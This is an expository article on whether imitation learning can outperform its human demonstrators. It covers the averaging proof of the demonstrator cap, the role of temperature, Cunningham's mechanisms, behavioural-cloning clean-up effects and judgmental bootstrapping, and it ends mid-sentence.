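# Whether Imitation Learning Can Exceed the Competence of Its Human Demonstrators

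## The claim that an imitator is capped by its demonstrators

Imitation learning trains a computer system on examples of what people did. The training data pair situations with actions, such as a view of the road with how the driver then turned the wheel, a chess position with the move a player made, or the opening of a sentence with the word the writer put next. The people who supplied the actions are the demonstrators, and the trained system is the imitator. In their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the task as approximating the demonstrators' policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

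Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, though few people think of that work as imitation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also start by imitating people, learning to predict the next word of human text. The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher score on some measure of success at the task, such as points, wins or correct answers.

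Many researchers hold that an imitator cannot score higher than its demonstrators, a claim called the demonstrator cap. Whether it is true depends on how the imitator learns and acts, and on what it means to be as good as the demonstrators.

### How an imitator learns and acts

Suppose that ten drivers reach the same junction and a camera records what each of them does. Six go straight on, three turn left and one turns right. A model starts with arbitrary probabilities for the three actions, and training adjusts them until they fit the record. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar machines, gives as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. For N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, and a policy π, it is

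Loss(π) = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the demonstrator took, averaged over all the records, with the sign reversed. It is low when the model gave high probabilities to the demonstrators' actions.

At the junction, a model that gives each action a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives 90% to going straight on and 5% to each turn has a higher loss, 1.26, because it gives so little probability to the turns, which four of the ten drivers made. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which a model reaches only by matching the drivers' own frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. This is true even if the right turn leads into a dead end, because the formula doesn't take into account where the roads go.

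The imitator acts by sampling. It draws an action at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it goes straight on about six times in ten. A language model does the same with tokens (words or pieces of words), adding each one to the text before drawing the next.

Whoever runs the imitator can also change the probabilities before it draws. The setting for this is the temperature, T. Each new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/T:

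new p(a) = p(a)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(b)^(1/T), with the sum running over all actions b

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model learned them. Lower values sharpen them and higher values flatten them, as the three actions at the junction show:

| Temperature | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

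For T = 0.5, the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the row in the table. When T is near 0, the imitator almost always picks the most likely action. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) brought the question of the cap into recent research on generative models. Its proofs use a slightly different formula, with exponentials of p/T, which gives different probabilities at moderate temperatures but the same choice near 0.

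Changing the temperature adds no information about the roads. It makes the most common action more or less likely but keeps the actions in the same order of probability. A driver who goes straight on 99.9% of the time does better than the ten drivers in the recording only if straight on was the right way.

### Four meanings of "as good as the demonstrators"

"As good as the demonstrators" is ambiguous when there is more than one demonstrator. Suppose two drivers, Ada and Bo, each supply half of the data. A driver's score is the share of junctions at which the driver chooses the best road. Half of the junctions are dry and half are icy.

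| | Dry roads | Icy roads | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Bo | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The claim that an imitator is capped by its demonstrators can mean that it does no better than their average, 55%, or no better than the best of them, Ada, who scores 60%. The cap could also be the score from using the best demonstrator in each situation, Ada on dry roads and Bo on ice, which is 75%. Or it could be the best that any human can do, including a rally driver who isn't in the data and scores 95%.

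Each mark is at least as high as those below it on the list, so an imitator that passes one also passes those below it. Whether an imitator can pass depends on the mark.

If the cap is taken to be the demonstrators' average score, it is close to exact. An imitator that copies Ada and Bo perfectly and samples at temperature 1 scores 65% on dry roads and 45% on ice, or 55% overall, and a short proof extends this result to any number of demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues compare the model with the best single demonstrator instead. They call it transcendence when a model's average test score is higher than that expert's, and they report chess models that sometimes reach this level.

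An imitator could reach 75% just by copying Ada on dry roads and Bo on ice. To exceed 75%, it would have to drive better than Ada on dry roads or better than Bo on ice, which it couldn't do only by choosing which of them to copy.

A system can beat all of its demonstrators without being superhuman. A chess program trained on beginners' games might defeat every one of those beginners and still lose to an ordinary club player. A program that copied only the world champion would be very strong without being better than the champion. Much of the disagreement about the cap comes from people measuring imitators against different standards.

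If there is only one demonstrator, the average, the best and the best in each situation are the same. In robotics, one expert often supplies all the examples, which may be why robotics papers state the cap with so little qualification. A language model's training text, however, comes from a very large number of people, who know different things and make different mistakes.

### The argument for the cap

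The argument starts from the training target, which is only human behaviour. The loss compares the model's probabilities with recorded actions and does not include the score. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) argues that if the expert is flawed and no reward signal corrects the learner, the learner picks up the expert's flaws. The quality of the demonstrations therefore sets a performance "ceiling", even if the imitation is perfect.

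The argument then assumes that a perfect learner hits this target. With unlimited records and a model that can represent any policy, the loss is lowest exactly where the model's probabilities equal the demonstrators', as at the junction. Real learners do not match the demonstrators exactly. In a task with many steps, a small error can lead the imitator into a situation that no demonstrator met, where it has no example to follow and is likely to err again. *Physical AI* therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

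An imitator that copies its demonstrators imperfectly could outperform them, for instance by not reproducing their slips. The weaker part of the argument for the cap is that its defenders tend to count every imperfection as a loss, which would make a perfect copy the best case.

The remaining premise is that behaving as humans do yields human scores. A policy that gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does, in every situation, will score the same as the demonstrator on average over many trials. This is hard to dispute when there is only one demonstrator. If there are several, the policy imitates a mixture of their behaviour, and the "human score" is their average.

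The conclusion also rests on two conditions that usually go unstated. The first is that the imitator acts at temperature 1, because at any other setting its behaviour differs from the demonstrators', even if it learned theirs perfectly. The second is that the test consists of situations the demonstrators could have handled under the same conditions. The survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mentions a case where the second condition fails. When the expert is a slow algorithm rather than a person, a network that imitates it can handle problems far larger than the expert could in practice. The survey lists this as a benefit of imitation and does not treat it as an exception to the cap, since the cap concerns the quality of solutions, not the speed of finding them.

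### Who asserts it

Unqualified statements of the cap are easy to find. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) states that imitation learning "cannot surpass demonstrator performance". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, says that the imitator can at best match the demonstrator. Its explanation is that imitation can reach whatever somebody can demonstrate, but not what people can judge but not demonstrate. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) says a system must explore the environment and collect new data to do better than its expert.

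These papers use the cap as a reason to add something to imitation, usually reinforcement learning. They do not set out to establish it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of such statements suggests. The Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis survey makes the more careful claim that an imitator is "by design" not generally intended to outperform the expert. This describes the method's purpose and leaves open whether an imitator can outperform the expert anyway.

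*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) disputes the claim in its general form. It accepts the cap where demonstrations are narrow or poor, because ordinary imitation has no direct means of discovering behaviour that is nowhere in the data. But it argues that the same loss applies equally well to human answers, solutions found by a search program, and samples filtered by reward, so any limit comes from the data and not from the loss. The point is sound, but it helps an opponent of the cap less than it seems to, because the cap is a claim about training that does not use the reward, and filtering samples by reward does use it.

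The most prominent recent statement of this claim is David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and played a central part in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner.

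Silver and Sutton argue partly that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. That would slow progress whether or not there is a cap. They also argue, more directly in support of a cap, that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them. For example, a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton hold that an AI system would have to do the same.

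This argument concerns the highest of the four marks, anything any human could do, so an imitator could beat every one of its demonstrators without contradicting it. The paper also describes an "impenetrable ceiling" for reinforcement learning in which human judges rate an action without seeing its consequences. Such a system cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. This limit comes from the raters and would apply even to a system that had never imitated anybody.

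Silver and Sutton's main example of an alternative to imitation is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a formal proving system. It won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for reinforcement learning, but it does not show how far a pure imitator could have got with the original hundred thousand proofs. Likewise, a superhuman result from a language model trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, as the search agent in *What Broke & Why* was, would neither confirm nor refute the cap.

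Sutton was blunter in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models learn from a situation and what a person did in it, so they have no standard for judging one answer right and another wrong. Patel replied that imitation might still get some answers right, giving learning from experience a starting point to build on. Citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he added that people learn to hunt seals by copying their elders, make small adjustments, and over generations come to know more than any of them could have worked out alone. Sutton accepted the account but called such imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. On either view, copying alone is not enough, since somebody has to make the adjustments and find out which of them help.

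Silver has since left DeepMind to act on this view. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver had founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and quoted him as saying on a 2025 podcast that the aim is to "go beyond what humans know". Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced in April 2026 that it was backing the company to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data.

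### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some researchers hope that an AI system that imitates people will be safe because it does only what people would do. If the cap holds, such a system may be safe but uncompetitive, since developers who want better than human results will turn to systems trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes. Christiano argued in 2016 that scaled-up imitation might stop working, rather than become dangerous, and that developers would then replace it or add to it. If the cap fails, imitation might stay competitive for longer, but the system might also be less safe than the people it learned from, because a system that does better than all its demonstrators is in some respect no longer doing what they did.

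## When the cap is a theorem

A perfect imitator at temperature 1 scores its demonstrators' average. Zhang and colleagues prove this for single-decision tasks, and the argument extends to longer tasks. Their short proof rests on four assumptions. Real imitators usually break at least one, and can then score above the best demonstrator or below the worst.

### The setting

There are k demonstrators, with policies π₁ to πₖ. Every situation s has some chance of appearing in the training data, and that chance is the same for all demonstrators. Each time a situation comes up, one demonstrator, picked at random with equal chances, takes an action a. The learner receives the situation and the action without the name of the person who acted, so its data come from the mixture of the demonstrators' policies:

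π̄(a | s) = (1/k) × Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

A function r(s, a) gives the score of each action in each situation. If q(s) is the share of the test that consists of situation s, the score of a policy π is

Score(π) = Σₛ q(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) × r(s, a)

The learner never receives r. It has unlimited data, can represent any policy, and picks the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss. These conditions are better than any real learner has. Even so, by Proposition 1 of the paper, at least one demonstrator scores at least as high as the learner, whatever the demonstrators and the test.

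### The proof

The proof begins by showing that the perfect imitator is the mixture π̄. In any situation, the loss of a policy π exceeds the loss of π̄ by

Σₐ π̄(a | s) × log( π̄(a | s) ÷ π(a | s) )

For every positive x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = π/π̄ shows that the sum above is at least Σₐ (π̄ − π), taken over the actions that the demonstrators sometimes choose. Over those actions, the π̄ probabilities add up to 1 and the π probabilities to at most 1, so the sum above is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π̄ are the same. Since every situation appears in the training data, a departure from π̄ in any of them raises the loss, so the learner ends up with π̄.

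The rest follows from the way the score depends on the policy. Each action contributes its probability times its score, so averaging the probabilities of several policies averages their scores:

Score(π̄) = (1/k) × [Score(π₁) + … + Score(πₖ)]

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, which completes the proof.

Three players win 30, 40 and 50 per cent of their games at a game decided by a single move. A perfect imitator of all three wins (30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 3 = 40 per cent, as if it picked one of them at random to copy in each game. That is better than the weakest player but worse than the strongest, whom it could match only if all three were equally good.

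The cap holds even if the demonstrators supply unequal amounts of data. If the strongest player supplies half of the games and the others a quarter each, the imitator wins 42.5 per cent, still below the strongest player's 50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an imitator might beat the best demonstrator if the sampling were not uniform. That would require the shares to change from one situation to another, because fixed shares always produce a weighted average.

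Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on sentences by simulated experts. Each expert knew a set fraction of the facts about a fictional world and made random errors about the rest. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that fraction, which is consistent with the proposition.

### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, one demonstrator plays each game from start to finish, and the score belongs to the whole game. Suppose that the imitator sees the full history h, meaning every situation and action so far. The early moves then carry information about which demonstrator is playing. Let Lᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities that demonstrator i would have given to the actions in h. The perfect imitator weights each demonstrator in proportion to Lᵢ(h), so it takes action a with probability

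π̂(a | h) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(h) × πᵢ(a | h) ÷ Σᵢ Lᵢ(h) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(h, a) ÷ Σᵢ Lᵢ(h)

where (h, a) is the history with the new action added. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole game cancels each numerator against the next denominator. What remains is the last numerator divided by the first denominator, which is k, because every Lᵢ is 1 before anyone has moved. The imitator therefore gives each full sequence of actions the average of the probabilities that the demonstrators give it.

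The opponent's replies and the dice rolls have the same probabilities whoever is playing. So the imitator is as likely to produce any given complete game as a demonstrator picked at random, and the imitator of the three players wins 40 per cent of its games, no matter how long they last.

No real copy is perfect, but a close one scores close to the average. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate an earlier theorem that limits the gap between two policies' scores by the distance between their sets of trajectories (complete runs of the task). The limit applies in both directions, so an imitator that wins more than 50 per cent of games when the mixture wins 40 must be playing a noticeably different set of games. The same paper notes that when an expert makes random errors, ordinary imitation is guaranteed only to come close to the expert with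 those errors included.

An imitator without memory sees only the present situation, so it cannot work out which demonstrator it is copying. Lacking memory need not change its average score. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy takes each action in each situation just as often on average, provided the present situation contains everything that affects what happens next. The two policies then have the same average score. The theorem also covers a mixture that picks a new demonstrator for each game.

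The imitator's individual runs can look different from the demonstrator's. Suppose a driver always circles a roundabout three times and then leaves. A memoryless imitator leaves with probability one quarter each time it passes the exit. It also makes three circuits on average, but it sometimes leaves at once and sometimes goes round ten times.

If the present situation omits something that affects the score, the imitator's average score can be higher or lower than the demonstrators'. Suppose Ada always turns left twice, Bo always turns right twice, and the imitator has no record of its first turn when it chooses its second. If the route requires two turns in the same direction, both drivers always arrive, but the imitator arrives only half the time. If the route requires one turn each way, the imitator still arrives half the time and beats both drivers by accident, since neither of them ever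 arrives.

### The assumptions and the routes past the cap

The proof needs all of the following:

- The demonstrators face the same situations in the same proportions.
- The imitator draws its actions at temperature 1.
- The test contains only situations that the training data cover.
- The imitator fits the data exactly.

When demonstrators face different situations, their shares of the data vary with the situation. Ada, who is better on dry roads, might supply 80% of the dry-road data, and Bo, who is better on ice, 80% of the icy-road data. A perfect copy at temperature 1 then chooses the best road 80% of the time on dry roads and 54% on ice, or 67% overall, compared with 60% for Ada alone and 50% for Bo. Abreu and colleagues call this favourable case skill selection. If each driver instead supplies 80% of the data for the roads they are worse on, the copy scores 43% overall, which is below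 both drivers.

The temperature matters because the proof relies on the fact that averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their scores. At lower temperatures, the imitator's score no longer has to equal that average. Near 0, the imitator in effect takes a vote among the demonstrators, and the vote can beat the best of them if they make different mistakes.

The proof assumes that every situation in the test also occurs in training, though the proportions may differ. If a situation never occurs in training, the loss does not depend on what a policy does there. Many policies therefore tie for the lowest loss, and the imitator's action depends on how it generalises from other cases. It may combine facts that no single demonstrator knew all of, or it may do something useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in their chess experiments, where the training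 data is extremely unlikely to cover every position after about move 15.

An imitator that cannot fit the data exactly may be unable to reproduce the demonstrators' errors. Suppose a room stays at 10 degrees and a person reads the thermometer four times as 9, 13, 10 and 12. An imitator that can only give one number for the room learns their mean, 11. The person's average squared error is 3.5 and the imitator's is 1. The difference, 2.5, equals the average squared gap between the imitator's answer and the person's readings.

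*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a general version of this for a strong model that learns from a weaker model's answers. If the strong model can represent the truth, it improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's answers.

A student's gain over its teacher has limits. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a student that stops training early, after it has learned the underlying pattern but before it has picked up the teacher's random variation. The student can avoid that variation, but it "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". If the teacher cannot represent part of the pattern, no choice of stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

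### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, reached a similar list from a different model. In this model, people observe the answers to some questions, guess the answers to others, and write answers down. A computer then learns to predict what they write. If there is only one person, who writes down every observation, and the computer generalises as that person does, it gives the person's answer to every question, including the wrong ones. This is the model's equivalent of the cap. Cunningham describes five ways the computer could do better.

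The simplest case is noise. People answer inconsistently, and the average of several answers has a smaller error than the individual answers do on average. Specialization also helps because people tend to write about what they know, so the typical written answer to a question about insects comes from an entomologist. This tendency reverses on subjects where the people who say the most are the least accurate, such as astrology, which is Cunningham's example.

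Interpolation means combining observations from different people. Imagine three switches, each of which adds a fixed amount to a dial when up and subtracts it when down. The amounts are 5, 2 and 1. Two people have each seen the dial with all the switches up (8). One has also seen it with only the second down (4), and the other with only the third down (6). Neither has seen enough to work out what the dial will show with both the second and the third down. Using the rule for guessing in Cunningham's model, the first person would guess −2 and the second −1. A computer that learns from both people's records has enough information to work out all three amounts and gives the right answer, 2.

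Priors are the assumptions a learner uses to fill in what it has not observed. A computer with better priors could find a pattern that the people who recorded the data had missed, such as a cycle in astronomical observations. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state. Many people can recognise a persuasive text but couldn't write one. A model that predicts their judgments accurately can search for the text they would rate highest.

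Most of these mechanisms match an assumption of the proof:

| Assumption that fails | What the imitator can then do | Cunningham's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | Leave out random errors | Noise |
| Same situations for all demonstrators | Answer as the people who know the subject | Specialization |
| Test covered by the training data | Combine or extend what it has learned | Interpolation, priors |
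| Exact fit | Miss errors that it cannot represent | Priors |
| None of the four | Search for what people would rate highest | Tacit knowledge |

Priors appear twice because they determine both what a learner does in new situations and which patterns in the data it can or will fit. Noise fits the table less neatly than it appears to, because temperature has no role in Cunningham's model, where the computer always gives the average answer and never samples.

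Tacit knowledge corresponds to none of the assumptions because using it changes the training target. The model learns how people judge actions instead of which actions they take, then searches for actions it predicts they would rate highly. This is closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation, so exceeding the demonstrators this way would not contradict the cap.

Cunningham also argues that removing noise and drawing on specialists could beat the best person overall, but that beating the best person on every question would take one of the other mechanisms. The second claim depends on comparing the computer with the closest answer anyone gave to each question. Removing noise can be enough to beat each person's average performance. If Ada picks the best road 90% of the time at every dry junction and Bo picks it 40% of the time, the best road makes up 65% of their combined choices, and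 an imitator near temperature 0 takes it every time.

### Why imitators often score below their demonstrators

The limits that keep an imitator from copying its demonstrators' errors can also keep it from copying their skill. Suppose the room's temperature really was 9, 13, 10 and 12 degrees, and the person read it correctly each time. The imitator that can only answer 11 now has an average squared error of 2.5, and the person has none. Developers have this problem when they train a small language model to copy a large one. Missing records have a similar effect. In Cunningham's model, a computer that learns from only some of a person's observations does worse than that person, on average, on questions outside the record. An imitator's small errors also accumulate in long tasks.

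The gap can be larger when demonstrators act on information the imitator doesn't have. If two situations look identical to the imitator but the demonstrator can tell them apart and acts differently in each, no policy available to the imitator matches the demonstrator in both, even with more data and a bigger model.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured this gap with simulated teachers, which they trained by reinforcement learning, and students that imitated them. In a task called Corners, an agent starts at the centre of a grid and must reach one of its four corners, but only the teacher observes which one. In TunnelVision, the teacher observes all the neighbouring cells of a grid with obstacles, and the student only the three in front of it. CollectHealth gives the teacher the positions of boxes to collect in a room, while the student has only camera images.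 The results for ordinary imitation were as follows:

| Task | Teacher | Student with less information | Student with matching information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 100% | 28% | 100% |

The 24% in Corners is about what an agent would get by walking to a random corner. In a fourth task, which rewards a simulated animal for running fast, the teacher scored 2,187 points and the student, which saw only half of each image, scored −268. With the full image, the student scored 2,113. The students almost match their teachers once they have the same information, so the missing information explains nearly all of the gap.

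Memory can make the problem worse. Suppose that drivers turn left when the radio reports that the road to the right is closed. An imitator without a radio sometimes turns left by chance, then treats its own turn as evidence that the road to the right is closed, because left turns were evidence of that in its training data. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions. It proposes training the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the hidden facts. The many-step proof avoids the problem by assuming that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who takes it.

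The RAIL method trains the teacher to act only on information the student could also obtain, so the teacher learns, for example, to turn and look before it moves. Students of such teachers succeeded in 100% of trials in Corners and TunnelVision and scored 98% in CollectHealth. This works because the demonstrator is a program that can be retrained, which is not possible when the data are records of what people have already done.

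## Removing random errors and voting among many demonstrators

An imitator sampled at temperature 1 makes its demonstrators' random mistakes about as often as they did. A lower temperature can remove these mistakes because it favors the most common action in each situation, which is the right one if the demonstrator usually gets it right and only sometimes slips. The same is true of a crowd whose members make different mistakes. Researchers found this effect with single demonstrators long before anyone trained a language model.

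### The clean-up effect

In 1969, R. A. Chambers and Donald Michie described BOXES, a program that balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program divided the possible states of the pole and cart into "boxes" and, while a person controlled the cart, recorded which way the person pushed in each box. When it took over, it always pushed the way the person had pushed most often in that box. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie quotes their explanation of why such a machine could do better than its trainer. They wrote that people act inconsistently even in the same situation, and one false step can be fatal, but the person's errors are "averaged out" in the machine's summary.

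BOXES in effect imitated one demonstrator at a temperature near 0. The gain can be large in long tasks. Suppose a person pushes the right way 98% of the time in every box, and a single wrong push drops the pole. The person gets through 100 pushes only 13% of the time. The right push is by far the most common in every box, so the program always chooses it and gets through every time.

Work of this kind picked up around 1990 under the name behavioural cloning. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) reviews the main experiments. In one, three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through the same plan: take-off, a climb to 2,000 feet, two turns, a descent and a landing. The simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. A learning program then built decision trees from each pilot's log. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no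 tests, such as "is the nose more than 4 degrees above the horizon?", that ends in an action. The program built a separate tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight.

The researchers then pruned the trees, removing branches based on few examples. Many of the pilots' actions were slips, or corrections needed after lapses in attention, and pruning seems to have removed these. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. Sammut calls this the clean-up effect.

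Pruning breaks two of the assumptions behind the demonstrator cap. A tree always takes the same action in a given situation, which corresponds to a temperature near 0, and a small tree cannot represent the rare exceptions in the log, so it does not fit the data exactly. The researchers also chose how much to prune by flying the trees in the simulator and cutting until the aircraft went out of control. The procedure therefore used some information about success, although the trees themselves learned only from the pilots' actions.

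How often the effect occurs is less clear. Michie reports that researchers observed it in all four tasks they had tried by then: pole balancing, flying, operating a container crane and scheduling a telephone production line. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) covers a similar set of studies but describes the effect as only "occasionally observed" in each. Sammut reports that the imitator on the production line did at least as well as the human scheduler, which is a weaker result than outperforming the scheduler.

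Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured the difference. One of the two researchers flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16 fighter, each with its own target altitude and bank angle. They used half of the turns for training and kept the other half for testing. The figures below are average distances from the target on the test turns, so lower is better:

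| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Imitator with simple trees | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Imitator with trees that combine several measurements | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The second imitator stayed closer to all three targets than the pilot did. Removing slips may not explain all of the gain. Camacho and Brazdil built the imitators to determine first whether a correction was necessary and then how large to make it, which may itself have made them fly more steadily than a person. The comparison also involved only one pilot.

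Bratko describes an experiment suggesting that an imitator can succeed while behaving quite differently from its demonstrator. Eight students tried to control a simulated pole and cart while seeing only four moving bars on a screen, without knowing what the bars stood for. Two of them succeeded at least once in 150 trials, then spent about a week trying to write down what they did as a program. None of their programs completed the task. One of the two, after learning what the system was, made two careful recordings of his own control and gave them to a learning program. It produced several controllers that worked, but one of them reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he had.

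Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) still use the term "clean-up effect" in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, where they report the effect with neural networks. They collected 472 examples of 25 amateurs flying three aerobatic manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X, including the Split-S, a half roll followed by a downward half loop. They scored each flight by its errors, such as drifting off the original heading or flying a loop that was not round. They then trained networks on either all the examples of a manoeuvre or the best 90, 75 or 60% of them.

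The best network for the Split-S flew five tests, and four of them scored among the top quarter of the human flights. That is better than a typical amateur, but it does not show that the network beat the best amateur. The network learned from only the highest-scoring 90% of the examples, so this was not pure imitation. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that five flights are too few for proper statistics.

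Removing a person's errors can also lower the score. Michie describes a version of pole balancing in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track in a set time. The human expert kept the cart near the middle, and small errors and corrections carried it across repeatedly. The imitator also stayed near the middle but balanced the pole more accurately, so it seldom crossed and scored poorly. The expert's actions were its only information about the purpose of the task.

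Clean demonstrations also teach imitators little about recovering from trouble. According to Sammut, the imitators of pilots and crane operators failed when the starting conditions changed or they were disturbed. A pilot who is already at the right height and heading in still air has nothing to do, so the recording contains few examples of recovery. Adding random turbulence to the simulator during the demonstrations made the imitators more robust. Sampling at a low temperature removes slips in situations that the demonstrator often met, but does little in situations that the demonstrator rarely met.

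### Models of human judges

Psychologists found a similar effect in people who make judgments from written information. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using each patient's profile on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. He modelled each psychologist as a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores. The weights were chosen to reproduce the psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' true diagnoses, so this is imitation learning in the strict sense. The models were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

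The literature calls this method bootstrapping. The usual explanation comes from the lens model, a framework for studying judgment that *Determinants of linear judgment* traces to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in 1952. It measures accuracy as the correlation, r, between a person's judgments and the truth, and splits it into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the available information predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the same information, with weights fitted to the judge, predicts the judge's answers. G is the correlation between the two sums, so it is high if the judge gives the information roughly the right weights. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors, so it is positive if the truth and the judge's answers tend to depart from their sums in the same direction on the same cases.

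A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that this sets Rₛ to 1, which no human judge achieves. The second term then disappears, and the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

Suppose G is 0.7, Rₑ is 0.5 and Rₛ is 0.8. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.28 and the model's is 0.35. If C is above about 0.13, the judge is more accurate than the model, because the judge's departures from the rule then contain enough valid information to outweigh the inconsistency. Goldberg found that the psychologists' departures did contain some valid information, but the models were still more accurate even though they lost this information along with the noise.

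Consistency may be only part of the explanation. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes argues that weighted sums beat clinical intuition even when the weights are not optimal for predicting the truth. In an earlier report, Dawes suggested that almost any weighted sum might be expected to beat human judges if each weight has the right sign, so that a higher school grade, for example, raises the predicted university grade. On this account, the judge supplies little more than the signs, and much of the gain comes from forcing the imitator to be simple. A more flexible imitator that could reproduce every quirk in the judge's reasoning would then gain less.

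Reviews of the later research agree that the models do well, but differ on how well. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled the results of many lens model studies and found the models more successful than the judges. The advantage was larger when researchers could check judgments against an objective outcome than when they used a test score or another person's opinion. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that the models' decisions and predictions were similar to the experts' in many studies, and that the models improved companies' production decisions in three. The gain from consistency alone is therefore probably modest in many cases.

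### Why a low temperature can beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues prove three results about imitators that act at low temperatures, in the same setting as their proof of the cap at temperature 1.

Their Proposition 2 compares the imitator with a policy that always takes the imitator's most likely action. If that policy scores higher than the best demonstrator, so does the imitator at every temperature below some threshold. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of every action except the most likely one shrinks towards 0, so the imitator's score approaches the policy's. For example, if the policy beats the best demonstrator by 5 points, the imitator also beats that demonstrator once the temperature is low enough to keep its score less than 5 points from the policy's. The converse also holds, because the temperatures below the threshold include 0, where the imitator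 and the policy are the same.

The paper's non-standard temperature formula does not affect this result. Under the standard formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions a and b is (p(a)/p(b))^(1/T). Under the paper's formula, it is e^((p(a) − p(b))/T). At a temperature of 1, the standard formula leaves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% unchanged, while the paper's formula changes them to about 43%, 32% and 26%. But if a is more likely than b, both ratios grow without limit as T approaches 0. If several actions tie for most likely, both formulas divide the probability equally among them in this limit.

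Proposition 2 leaves open whether the likeliest action is any good. Proposition 3 gives a case where it always is. A single demonstrator knows the best action in every situation but, with probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), picks one of the n possible actions at random instead. If there is one best action, the demonstrator takes it with probability

(1 − ρ) + ρ/n

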